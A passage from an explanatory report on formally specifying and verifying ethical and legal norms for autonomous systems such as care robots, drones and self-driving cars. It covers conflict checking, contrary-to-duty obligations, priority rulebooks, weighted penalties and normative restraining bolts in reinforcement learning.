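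The experts confirmed every reported conflict and redundancy, but not all of these problems reflect a clash of values. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. The drone's rules had many redundancies because it could do so little that most experts wrote similar rules.

The last two rows of the table concern the machines themselves. A design passes if the rule allows every sequence of events the design can produce, which is a universal property. The dressing robot failed because an engineer had added a requirement to call support within one minute of a fall. Another rule gives the user two minutes to agree to a second attempt after the robot abandons dressing, and the robot may not call support during that time. If the user falls and the robot then abandons dressing, it cannot meet both requirements.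 A domain expert decided to relax the one-minute limit.

Checking the dressing robot's rules for conflicts and redundancies took less than 40 minutes. With all the time limits eight times longer, the redundancy check for the full set of rules did not finish in six hours, because the model checker counts time in steps.

Comparing rules in pairs misses conflicts that need three rules. Feng and colleagues instead analyse the whole set with a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a situation in which given formulas are all true. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper about their tool, lists five problems that it detects:

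| Problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a breach | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but must not open them for 40 minutes |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a breach in some situations | A smoke alarm goes off just after a fall |
| Redundancy | Dropping the rule allows no new behaviour | Other rules already require the curtains to open within 20 minutes |
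| Restrictiveness | The rules rule out something the system is for | The robot has to leave a fallen user too soon |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something harmful | Patients can disconnect their health sensors, if this is considered harmful |

Feng and colleagues applied the tool to 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a hospital triage system and self-driving cars. It found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. (These four counts add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 62 problems.) The experts dismissed another six warnings about insufficiency as spurious. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the experts had already reviewed the rules by hand. Each analysis took less than a minute.

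The results may overstate how well the tool works, since the experts who wrote the rules and judged the warnings also co-wrote the paper, though they had not developed the method. The search for situational conflicts is also incomplete. It looks for cases where bans cover the whole period in which a required event can happen, so it can miss less direct conflicts.

Changes in consent can also cause conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect and forbids this. Stopping would defeat the purpose of monitoring, so the controller has no acceptable option. The tool can report the conflict, but people have to decide how to resolve it.

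Calinescu and colleagues want SLEEC rules to cover AI agents without bodies too, such as a telehealth chatbot that adapts its content and tone to the user's culture and disabilities. If the chatbot can message a nurse, sending the message is an event, so a rule can require or forbid it. Rules about tone are harder to write, because they need a measure of it, and somebody has to define what counts as condescending. If a language model makes that judgement, a proof about the rule is only as reliable as the model's judgement. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help the people who write the rules, because those without technical training find a model checker's counterexamples hard to interpret.

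### Permissions that no run can test

Merging R2 into R1 preserves everything needed to decide whether the robot has broken a norm, but the merged formula no longer shows that R2 was a separate permission. A household that never had R2 and wrote R1 from the start as "not in the bedroom without consent or an alarm" would get the same formula.

A weak permission, such as the robot's permission to be in the kitchen, doesn't change any formula. Nobody can violate it, so we can't confirm or refute it from a record of the robot's behaviour. To check it, we have to examine the norms, for example by using the prover to test whether a duty to stay out of the kitchen follows from them.

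The household may also want the robot to be able to use its permissions. R2 exists so that the robot can help a resident who has fallen, but it is useless if other norms always prevent the robot from acting on it. Feng and colleagues' check for restrictiveness can detect this problem. In their example, a robot must call support within ten minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although the designers wanted it to be able to stay for at least 30. The check tests whether at least one sequence of events obeys all the rules and includes the desired behaviour. It covers only the rules, so it would not detect physical limits such as a battery that lasts ten minutes.

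### Making a permitted act available

To require that the robot can actually use a permission, we need a statement about its possible next steps:

AG(q → EX p)

This means that in every reachable state where q is true, at least one possible next state has p. For R2, q is "alarm" and p is "bedroom". (The robot must be waiting at the bedroom door, since otherwise one step would not be enough.)

This requirement is existential, so checking it on an over-approximating model can give a false positive. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, an alarm sounds throughout, and the bedroom door is jammed. The detailed model M includes the jammed door, and the abstraction N omits it.

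| State | Possible next states in M | Possible next states in N |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Hall | Hall, Bedroom |
| Bedroom | Bedroom | Bedroom |

N has every transition of M and one more, so it over-approximates M. On N, the robot can be in the bedroom at the next step from either state, so AG(alarm → EX bedroom) is true. On M, the robot can never leave the hall, so the formula is false. An engineer who checked only N would wrongly conclude that the real robot can reach the resident.

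The formula can also be false on N when it is true on M. Suppose the door works in every reachable state of M, but M also contains an unreachable state in which the door is jammed. If N adds a transition into that state, the formula becomes false on N. Because the formula combines "all reachable states" with "some next state", neither result on N reliably shows whether it is true on M.

The universal property AG(alarm → AX bedroom) requires the robot to be in the bedroom at the next step whenever there is an alarm, whatever else happens. This turns the permission to enter into a duty, so the robot would have to enter even if a nurse was already helping the resident.

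An engineer can prove the original requirement on a model with must transitions. With an ordinary model checker, the engineer can instead add the label "can enter" to the states of M from which the robot can enter at the next step. An abstract state gets the label only if all its concrete states have it. The requirement then becomes G(alarm → can enter), a safety property that the engineer can prove on N.

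The engineer still has to show on M that the label is correct, for instance that the robot can enter whenever the door is unlocked and the battery is charged. The label must also exclude cases where the robot gets in only because a visitor carries it through the door, even though EX bedroom is also true then.

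## Duties after a violation in temporal specifications

A single temporal formula for both R1 and R3 would have to forbid the robot to intrude and also distinguish a short intrusion from a long one. Let "intruding" mean that the robot is in the bedroom with neither consent nor an alarm. The two compliance formulas are:

- **R1:** G¬intruding
- **R3:** G(intruding → (X¬bedroom ∨ XX¬bedroom))

Joining the two formulas with "and" gives a formula equivalent to R1 alone. If the first formula is true of a run, the robot never intrudes, so the "if" part of the second is never true and the second holds automatically. If the engineer keeps only the second formula, the robot may enter at any time, provided that it soon leaves.

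### Full and weak compliance

Neufeld and colleagues showed that this problem is general. They consider a primary obligation O(p|q) together with a contrary-to-duty obligation O(r|s), where s is true exactly when q is true and p is false. For the robot, q is "neither consent nor alarm", p is "outside the bedroom", s is "intruding" and r is "outside within two steps". They define two standards:

- A run is **fully compliant** with a set of norms if it violates none of them.
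- A run is **weakly compliant** if, for every obligation it violates, the set contains a contrary-to-duty obligation for that violation, and the run complies with it.

Every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant under these definitions. (In the formulas for the Privacy Act, "weakly compliant" covered only runs with a violation that somebody made good.)

Suppose there is never any consent or alarm. The standards then give these verdicts:

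| What the robot does | R1 | R3 | Fully compliant | Weakly compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays outside | Kept | Not triggered | Yes | Yes |
| Spends two steps in the bedroom and one outside, over and over | Broken | Kept | No | Yes |
| Spends three steps in the bedroom once, then stays outside | Broken | Broken | No | No |

A robot that spends two thirds of its time in the bedroom is weakly compliant, but one that overstays once by a single step is not.

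### Why one of the duties drops out

Neufeld and colleagues' first proposition is that the secondary duty is redundant under full compliance. Removing it from the set leaves the same fully compliant runs, provided that no other norm conflicts with the two duties. The proof is short:

1. A run that violates no norm in the whole set also violates none in the smaller set.
2. Conversely, take a run that is fully compliant with the smaller set. It complies with the primary duty, so p is never false while q is true.
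3. This means that s is never true and nothing triggers the secondary duty. The run cannot violate that duty, so it is fully compliant with the whole set.

The second proposition is that the primary duty is usually redundant under weak compliance. It also requires that no other norm depends on the primary duty being in force and that the secondary duty has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. We further assume that the primary duty is not a response to the violation of another norm.

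1. Take a run that is weakly compliant with the whole set, and remove the primary duty. For every other norm that the run violates, the corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation is still in the set, and the run still complies with it. The run is therefore weakly compliant with the smaller set.
2. Conversely, take a run that is weakly compliant with the smaller set. If it violated the secondary duty, there would be no further duty to make up for this, so it must comply with the secondary duty.
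3. Put the primary duty back. If the run violates it, the run still complies with the secondary duty, which is all that weak compliance requires.

The Privacy Act does not meet the first extra condition, because its ban on collecting medical information applies only where its ban on collecting personal information does. Removing the ban on collecting personal information would also remove the ban on collecting medical information.

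To see why the other condition matters, suppose the household adds a rule that a robot which breaks R3 must message the relatives. A robot enters without clearance, overstays and sends the message. If R1 is not in the set, the robot is weakly compliant, because it obeyed the duty that follows a breach of R3. Adding R1 to the set makes the robot no longer weakly compliant, because the duty that follows a breach of R1 is R3, which it broke.

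### Fines and gentle murder

Weak compliance suits rules where fulfilling the second duty makes up for violating the first. If a borrower returns a library book late and pays the $2 fine, the borrower owes the library nothing more. Governatori calls such duties compensatory, and distinguishes them from duties that apply whenever somebody does the forbidden thing. "If you collect personal information, destroy it" would apply even to a company that collected the information under a court order and might have to keep it. A compensatory duty applies only if somebody violated a prohibition that was in force.

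Neufeld and colleagues point out that weak compliance fails for Forrester's gentle murder. A killer who kills gently is weakly compliant, but the duty to kill gently does not permit killing. R3 is similar, since the household wants the robot to leave quickly but does not permit short visits.

Logicians differ over how far a secondary duty resembles an exception. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, argue that it is a special kind of exception. Someone subject to the rule "do this or face a sanction" has two acceptable options, although the second is less ideal. Hatschka and colleagues object to treating such duties as exceptions. In their cottage example, the exception "there may be a fence if it is white" partly loses the original ban on fences, because even a white fence remains undesirable. But Governatori and Rotolo also hold that a norm stays in force when someone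 violates it, so both sides need a way to record that a white fence is worse than no fence, which weak compliance does not provide.

### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried both standards on their merchant game. In dangerous areas of the forest, bandits attack the merchant, who can fight, try to escape or negotiate. A "pacifist" merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate. Handing over its goods counts as negotiating. The merchant has to cross one dangerous area to leave home, and later chooses between a safe route and a more rewarding dangerous one.

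| Method | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | G¬danger | The merchant cannot leave home |
| Weak compliance | G(danger → (goods ∧ X¬goods)) | The best path goes through both dangerous areas |
| Normative supervisor | Choose a compliant action, or the lesser evil if there is none | The merchant takes the intended route |

The formula for weak compliance requires a merchant in danger to have goods and, one step later, to have none. It comes from deleting the ban on dangerous areas and running the algorithm again, so it does not discourage the merchant from taking the dangerous route.

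As with the environmentally friendly merchant, Neufeld and colleagues chose the paths for the LTL formulas by hand instead of having an agent learn them. Hand-chosen paths are enough to show that one formula is too strict and the other too lax, because both problems concern which paths the formulas allow.

The supervisor succeeds because it checks which actions are available. It lets the merchant into danger only when there is no compliant alternative.

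### Separate conditions and graded verdicts

An engineer can keep both duties by leaving their violation conditions separate:

- **Violation of R1:** F intruding
- **Violation of R3:** F(intruding ∧ X bedroom ∧ XX bedroom)

The robot that stays outside satisfies neither condition, the one that keeps coming and going satisfies only the first, and the one that overstays satisfies both. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to minimise penalties for violations and report that this works in case studies with contrary-to-duty obligations.

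*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests grading the penalty by how much of the normative system the agent violates. If the penalty were the same for breaking R1 alone as for breaking both norms, the agent would have no reason to leave the bedroom within two steps.

Separate conditions show which norms the robot broke, but not how the norms are related. If the robot broke R1 and kept R3, keeping R3 could have fully compensated for the violation of R1 or only made it less serious.

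Graded verdicts add an order. The engineer can sort runs into three classes:

1. **No intrusion:** G¬intruding
2. **Only short intrusions:** F intruding ∧ G(intruding → (X¬bedroom ∨ XX¬bedroom))
3. **At least one long intrusion:** F(intruding ∧ X bedroom ∧ XX bedroom)

Alechina and colleagues used the same method for the Privacy Act, and the classes match the dyadic ranking of worlds for R1 and R3. However, one short intrusion and a thousand both fall in the second class.

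The formula for the second class is not a safety property. A robot that stays outside forever does not satisfy it, but no finite prefix of its run proves this, because the robot could still intrude later. An engineer who only wants to rule out the third class can use R3's formula instead.

### Compensation chains

Governatori and Rotolo write the order of duties into the norm. In their logic, p ⊗ r means that p is obligatory and that, if p fails, r is obligatory as a repair. Longer chains are possible, so p ⊗ r ⊗ t makes t obligatory if r fails too.

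The logic has rules for building chains. From "when q, p is obligatory" and "when q and not p, r is obligatory", we can derive "when q, p ⊗ r", and then discard the two original norms because the chain includes their content. R1 and R3 become:

not cleared: outside ⊗ leave

A situation gets one of three verdicts on a chain:

- **Ideal:** the chain's condition is false, or its first duty is fulfilled.
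- **Sub-ideal:** the first duty fails, but a later one is fulfilled.
- **Non-ideal:** all the duties fail.

We have to combine the norms before judging a situation. If an intruding robot leaves in time, its situation is non-ideal under R1 alone, because R1 provides no repair, but sub-ideal under the chain.

Chains and weak compliance also treat the rule about messaging the relatives differently. Under "outside ⊗ leave ⊗ message", a robot that enters, overstays and sends the message is sub-ideal, although it is not weakly compliant. But a robot that enters and leaves in time is also sub-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo mention degrees of violation as a topic for future work.

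Their logic evaluates situations, which are sets of simple facts, rather than runs. "Leave" therefore has to be a single label, and the logic cannot check that the label means "within two steps". They also leave open what the negation of a chain means. We would need that negation to state that killing gently does not repair a killing. Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proved that a substantial fragment of the logic translates into classical modal logic, so much of it needs no special machinery.

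Governatori's later version of ⊗ for LTL does apply to runs, but it loses the order. In his treatment of the Privacy Act, the formula has to hold at every moment. G(p ⊗ r) is then equivalent to G(¬p → F r) if p is a condition on single states:

- If p fails at some moment, p ⊗ r can hold at that moment only if r holds then or later.
- Conversely, suppose that r follows every failure of p. At any moment, either p holds from then on, or it fails later and r follows. In both cases p ⊗ r is true.

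The result is the secondary duty alone, without a deadline, just as the second proposition would lead us to expect.

### A chain on a simulated robot

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain to control a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid whose centre cell is normally forbidden. One rule is "not in the centre ⊗ leave the centre". When the second duty applies, the planner's new goal is the nearest legal cell.

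In one experiment with 400 runs, a new rule took effect partway through. The cube was in the centre then in 152 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there with permission, which the new rule revoked. A care robot is in the same position when a resident withdraws consent while the robot is at the bedside. Under the duty to leave, the cube was out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

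In the main experiment, the agent that rejects any action it predicts to be illegal received the duty to leave 129 times. In 68 of these cases, the cube had never been in the forbidden cell, and the learned model that estimates its position from camera images was wrong. These errors came from perception rather than from spurious runs of an abstraction. No choice of logic would have prevented them, because the reasoner worked correctly from a wrong position.

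### Storing violations in the model

Another method stores past violations as facts that later norms can refer to. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) describes a language, còir, in which each norm has a condition that activates it, a goal, a condition that ends it and, for obligations, a deadline. A recorded violation activates a contrary-to-duty norm. For the care robot, a recorded breach of R1 would activate R3.

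Their example is a coast guard team of drones, helicopters and boats. If an unauthorised boat enters a restricted area, somebody must intercept it within three steps. If nobody does, somebody must send a report to headquarters within another three. (Gasparini and colleagues call such deadlines liveness properties, but in Alpern and Schneider's sense they are safety properties.)

Gasparini and colleagues implemented the language in Maude, which includes a model checker for LTL. Violations are part of the model's state, so LTL formulas can refer to them, and the engineer can test whether a norm means what its author intended. One draft norm required exactly one team member to intercept the boat. Gasparini and colleagues used the model checker to test whether a drone and a helicopter intercepting together would always count as a violation. It found a run in which they started at different times,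 so the obligation was already fulfilled when the second one joined in. They fixed this by combining an obligation to intercept with a ban on more than one interceptor.

The records and timers make the model much larger:

| Team members | Unauthorised boats | Deadlines | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 steps | 243,994 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 steps | 870,165 | 25 hours |
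| 3 | 2 | 1 step | 75,245 | 16 minutes |

An engineer who only wants to know whether the agent has the right duty after a violation can start the check at the violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) does this for an agent that ought to reach a checkpoint but may slip towards a playground, in which case it ought to return to the start. The check forces the agent to move towards the playground and then tests whether the secondary duty, to return to the start, holds in the resulting state. This avoids the problem of the vanishing secondary duty, because the primary duty has already failed. The check does not show whether the agent could have avoided the violation.

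### Excuses on a simplified model

R3's formula, like R1's, is a safety property, because three consecutive steps in the bedroom, beginning with an intrusion, are enough to violate it whatever happens later. Both formulas must hold on all runs, so a proof of either on an over-approximating model N also applies to the detailed model M. The two norms can share a label for the bedroom because being outside it fulfils both duties.

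But the merchant's supervisor followed a different kind of rule, which allows breaking the primary duty only when no available action avoids it. An action is safe in a state if none of its possible outcomes there breaches the duty. The robot is excused in a state if no action available there is safe. A run records what the robot did but not what else it could have done, so an LTL formula can express this rule only if a label marks the states where the robot is excused.

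An abstraction can produce such excuses falsely. The following example was constructed for this report from the definitions of an excuse and an over-approximation. The robot is in the hall, and there is never any consent or alarm. It can either wait or take a short cut through the bedroom. M has two hall states. The robot's brake works in one and has failed in the other, where a waiting robot may roll into the bedroom. The robot starts with a working brake, which never fails, so no run of M reaches the state with the failed brake. N leaves out the brake and merges the two hall states.

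| Action in the hall | Possible outcomes in M, with a working brake | Possible outcomes in N |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hall | Hall, Bedroom |
| Take the short cut | Bedroom | Bedroom |

From the bedroom, both actions lead back to the hall in both models.

In M, waiting is safe, so a robot that takes the short cut has no excuse. In N, waiting has a spurious outcome in the bedroom, so neither action is safe and the robot has an excuse for taking the short cut. The claim "the robot breaks R1 only when it has an excuse" is therefore true on N and false on M. Checking R1 itself would not have misled the engineer, because G¬intruding is false on both models.

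The preservation theorem does not apply because an excuse requires that every action have *some* bad outcome, which is an existential claim. Extra outcomes in N can make this claim true. If the same actions are available in all merged states, every genuine excuse still holds in N, because N keeps every bad outcome of M. If the available actions differ, N may also contain a safe action that the robot does not really have, so a genuine excuse may no longer hold.

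The engineer can prevent false excuses by treating them like clearance, so that an abstract state excuses the robot only if all its concrete states do. The merged hall state then gives no excuse, because a robot with a working brake can wait, and the model checker correctly reports the short cut as a violation. If the brake could really fail, the stricter labelling would also count it as a violation when a robot rolled into the bedroom because its brake had failed, and the engineer would have to separate the two hall states again.

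## Conflicting norms: priorities, weights and learned trade-offs

Suppose the resident asks for privacy and misses a tablet at the same moment, step 0, and the request stays in force for the next five steps. R4 requires the robot to message the nurse by step 5, and R5 forbids this until step 6. Let "privacy" be true at every step at which the request is in force. If we ignore messages to relatives, the compliance formula for the two norms together is:

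G(missed → (nurse ∨ X nurse ∨ … ∨ X⁵ nurse)) ∧ G(privacy → ¬nurse)

No run that starts this way satisfies it:

| What the robot does | R4 | R5 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one message, at step 5 | Kept | Broken once | False |
| Sends a message at every step from 0 to 5 | Kept | Broken six times | False |
| Sends one message, at step 6 | Broken, one step late | Kept | False |
| Never sends a message | Broken | Kept | False |

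One message during privacy is better than six, and a late message is better than none, but the formula is false for all four runs. A planner that looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) most likely to satisfy the formula has the same problem. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that if every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, no policy counts as better than another.

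The conflict also affects unrelated norms. If the engineer joins the formulas for all five norms with "and", one unavoidable breach of R5 makes the whole formula false, so the planner no longer favours plans that keep the robot out of the bedroom. SDL has a similar problem because axiom D turns the conflict into a contradiction, from which anything follows.

### Where norms conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz define a conflict as two obligations that cannot both be fulfilled. Obligations can be incompatible for several reasons, and each reason requires a different check.

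| Source of the conflict | Example | What the engineer has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The norms contradict each other whenever both apply | The hall light must be on at night, and it must be off at night | The norms alone |
| The norms contradict each other after certain events | R4 and R5, when privacy outlasts the deadline | The norms and the possible sequences of events |
| The environment prevents the agent from obeying both | The robot must be at its charger and at the resident's side | A model of the robot and the flat |

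The checks for SLEEC rules can find a conflict like the one between R4 and R5, but not one that depends on where the charger is.

Even a single norm can be impossible to keep. Kasenberg and Scheutz test their method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that must ensure all rooms are always clean, but a person keeps making new messes and the robot sometimes has to stop to charge its battery.

The engineer can find conflicts of this last sort by searching a model. R4 and R5 conflict in a state if every run from that state breaks at least one of them. This is a universal claim, so the preservation theorem applies to it. If the norms conflict in a state of the over-approximating model N, they conflict in every state of the detailed model M that this abstract state represents. The engineer has to check separately whether the robot can reach any of those states. If merged states have different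 labels, a search for conflicts can count only definite breaches, whereas a proof of compliance has to count all possible ones.

A run of N that appears to keep both norms is less reliable, because M may have no matching run. Suppose a privacy request in M always lasts eight steps, but N leaves out the countdown, so privacy can end at any step. N then has a run in which the resident asks for privacy and misses a tablet, privacy ends two steps later, and the robot tells the nurse in time. M has no such run. Even a run that does exist in M may be of little use, because it may depend on the resident lifting the request early, which the robot does not control.

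### Strict priority

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to rank the norms. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the company nuTonomy did this for its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of ranked rules. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car's.

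Because the rules are numerical, they still guide the car after a violation. For example, a speed rule can measure how long the car exceeds 45 km/h, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. A rule about hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to them, so a car that cannot avoid a collision will still brake.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-ranked rule more than x does. If the rulebook ranks every pair of rules, this ordering is lexicographic, so a lower-ranked rule matters only when x and y violate every higher-ranked rule equally.

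For the care robot, let the R4 rule measure how late the message is, and let the R5 rule count messages sent during privacy. The four runs then have this order:

| Ranking | Order of the runs, best first |
|---|---|
| R4 above R5 | One message at step 5; six messages; one message at step 6; no message |
| R5 above R4 | One message at step 6; no message; one message at step 5; six messages |
| No ranking | One message at step 5 beats six, and one at step 6 beats none; nothing else is settled |

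If R4 has the highest priority, sending six intrusive messages is better than sending a single message one step late. Many households would disagree, but strict priority does not allow a small violation of a higher norm in exchange for fewer violations of a lower one.

In Censi and colleagues' simplest driving example, a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line. It crosses because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. A planning experiment shows how much the ranking matters. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. Even at its maximum braking of 3.5 metres per second squared, the car would need almost 13 metres to stop.

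If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, but is not to blame.

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. When a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, for example, a car can pass too close to it or cross the lane boundary. If neither the clearance rule nor the lane rule ranks above the other, the developer may choose either manoeuvre and can add a ranking later. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook. The developer can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into a suitable combined measure such as a weighted sum, or add a new rule below all the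 others, since a new rule higher up could reverse earlier preferences.

Their production rulebooks had about 15 rules for self-driving cars operating in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals. They also thought that public regulation, not engineers, should settle the rankings that concern safety and liability.

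### The least unethical plan

An agent can also apply a ranking to its own plans. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues add this kind of ethical reasoning to a program that controls an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The program compares its available plans and carries out the most ethical one. They verified that the program acts unethically only when none of its other options is more ethical.

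In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed this into a general framework for agents whose top-level decisions come from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They proved that an agent given an ethical policy chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

Suppose an aircraft has lost power and has only two plans, to land on a road or in a field. If it wrongly believes that the field is empty, it may land among people without violating the verified property. The property also allows a terrible choice if every available plan is terrible. It covers only how the program makes decisions, so it can be proved without a perfect model of the world.

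The proof also takes the ethical policy as given. Dennis and Fisher (2024) note in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct.

### Weighing violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a numerical weight instead of a rank. They translate each norm's LTL formula into an automaton that reads the run. At every step, the agent chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton skips the step and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

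The vacuum robot has four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, and vacuuming up the puddle carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor, and the person has a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and damages itself.

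In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone and will probably still be talking when the robot arrives. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass carries a penalty of 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot interrupts and never cleans up.

Almost all of the 103.96 is the penalty for a permanently dirty room, which the discount factor limits to 100. With a discount factor of 0.995, the limit would be 200 and the total nearly 204, so the robot would damage itself to remove the glass. Doubling the weight of cleanliness would have the same effect. The discount factor therefore helps determine what the robot ought to do, though engineers often treat it as a technical setting. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether a future violation is less wrong than a present one.

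The weights also determine how much risk of injury the robot accepts. Since 200 is 0.5% of 40,000, the robot will damage itself to prevent an injury only if the injury's probability is above roughly 0.5%. Under strict priority, it would do so however small that probability.

The method has two practical limits. The planner needs the probability of every outcome of every action. It also has to consider every combination of norms the agent might suspend, so ten norms turn each ordinary action into 1,024 options.

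### Normative restraining bolts

Reinforcement learning does not require known probabilities, because the agent learns by trial and error. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their method gives a learning agent extra reward for satisfying temporal formulas. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues adapted it into the normative restraining bolt, which penalizes the agent whenever the automaton for a violation condition detects a breach, and then resets the automaton. The automata read the agent's actions as well as the labels of each state.

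The agent also observes the state of every automaton, so it can tell, for example, that a missed tablet is still unreported. This is necessary because ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the present situation, but whether silence breaks R4 depends on the past. The automaton's state stores the relevant part of that past.

If the penalties are 10 for breaking R4 and 1 for each message during privacy, the care robot's four runs incur total penalties of 1, 6, 10 and 10, ignoring discounting. The robot learns to send one message. But sending the message one step late incurs the same penalty as not sending it, because the violation condition for R4 is met once, at the deadline. To make the late message worth sending, the engineer has to add a contrary-to-duty norm with its own penalty.

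Neufeld and colleagues use a small example to show why rewards for compliance can fail. A merchant has to leave a dangerous area and then pass a rock and a tree on the way to a market. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering one. A norm forbids extracting wood from trees, and the merchant receives a reward r for each step at which it has complied. The discount factor is 0.9.

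- To make obeying better than taking the wood, r must be more than 103.14.
- The merchant can also stay in the dangerous area, where it keeps trying to escape and keeps failing. It collects r at each of 15 steps and then loses 50 points. To make obeying better than this, r must be less than 59.99.

No r meets both conditions. If the merchant instead loses r whenever it takes wood, it no longer gains reward by staying in danger, so only the first condition remains, and any penalty above 103.14 meets it.

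The 2024 case studies also include the pacifist merchant, which must avoid danger and give up its goods if attacked. The penalties are 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading during an attack. The merchant learns to unload in the first dangerous area, which it cannot avoid, and to go round the second, as intended. Neither full nor weak compliance could produce this behaviour. Without the reset, the merchant would not have avoided the second area, because after one violation it would have incurred the penalty whether or not it entered.

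Neufeld and colleagues represent a permission as a reward that cancels a penalty. The environmentally friendly merchant loses 100 points for extracting wood but gets them back if it isn't carrying any, so it learns to extract wood once. In another case, the merchant loses 50 points if it doesn't reach the market before sunset, and it learns to take a shorter, less profitable route.

### Calculating the penalties

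Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculate them instead. They treat each norm as a separate objective alongside the agent's task, and for each norm the agent learns a separate estimate of how its actions will affect future violations. The engineer can therefore switch off a norm by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining the agent.

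A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, it minimises the expected number of violations of every norm at once. Later violations count for less, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method. Such a policy provably exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms. In a dilemma there is no such action, so the engineer supplies a strict ranking of the norms, with the agent's own task at the bottom. An algorithm then calculates penalties that enforce the ranking.

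Neufeld and colleagues later reported that calculating the penalties for two norms needed up to 256 GB of memory, even though the environment was fairly small.

### The Pac-Man experiments

For larger environments, Neufeld and colleagues combined restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates what to do instead of looking it up in a table. In their Pac-Man maze, the player collects 55 food pellets while two ghosts wander about at random. Eating either of the two power pellets makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. They tested six sets of norms:

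| Set | Norms |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Never eat a ghost |
| Vegetarian | Never eat a ghost, but blue ghosts are permitted |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | Hungry and vegan, which conflict |
| HungryVegetarian | Hungry and vegetarian |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | Hungry and vegan, plus a duty to give up a turn after eating a ghost |

Where norms conflict, the hungry norm has priority. In HungryVegan, the ideal player therefore eats exactly one ghost per game.

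Neufeld and colleagues trained the agents with two standard algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. To find good penalties, they tried 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms. They trained five policies for each combination and tested each on 1,000 games. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so the search takes about 2,500 core-hours for each of the hardest sets.

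With the chosen penalties, they trained 20 new policies per algorithm and ran each for 10,000 games. On the vegan norm alone, both algorithms averaged fewer than 0.01 violations per game, compared with about 3.7 for agents without norms. The results for the combined sets were:

| Set | Algorithm | Games that broke the hungry norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
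| HungryVegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
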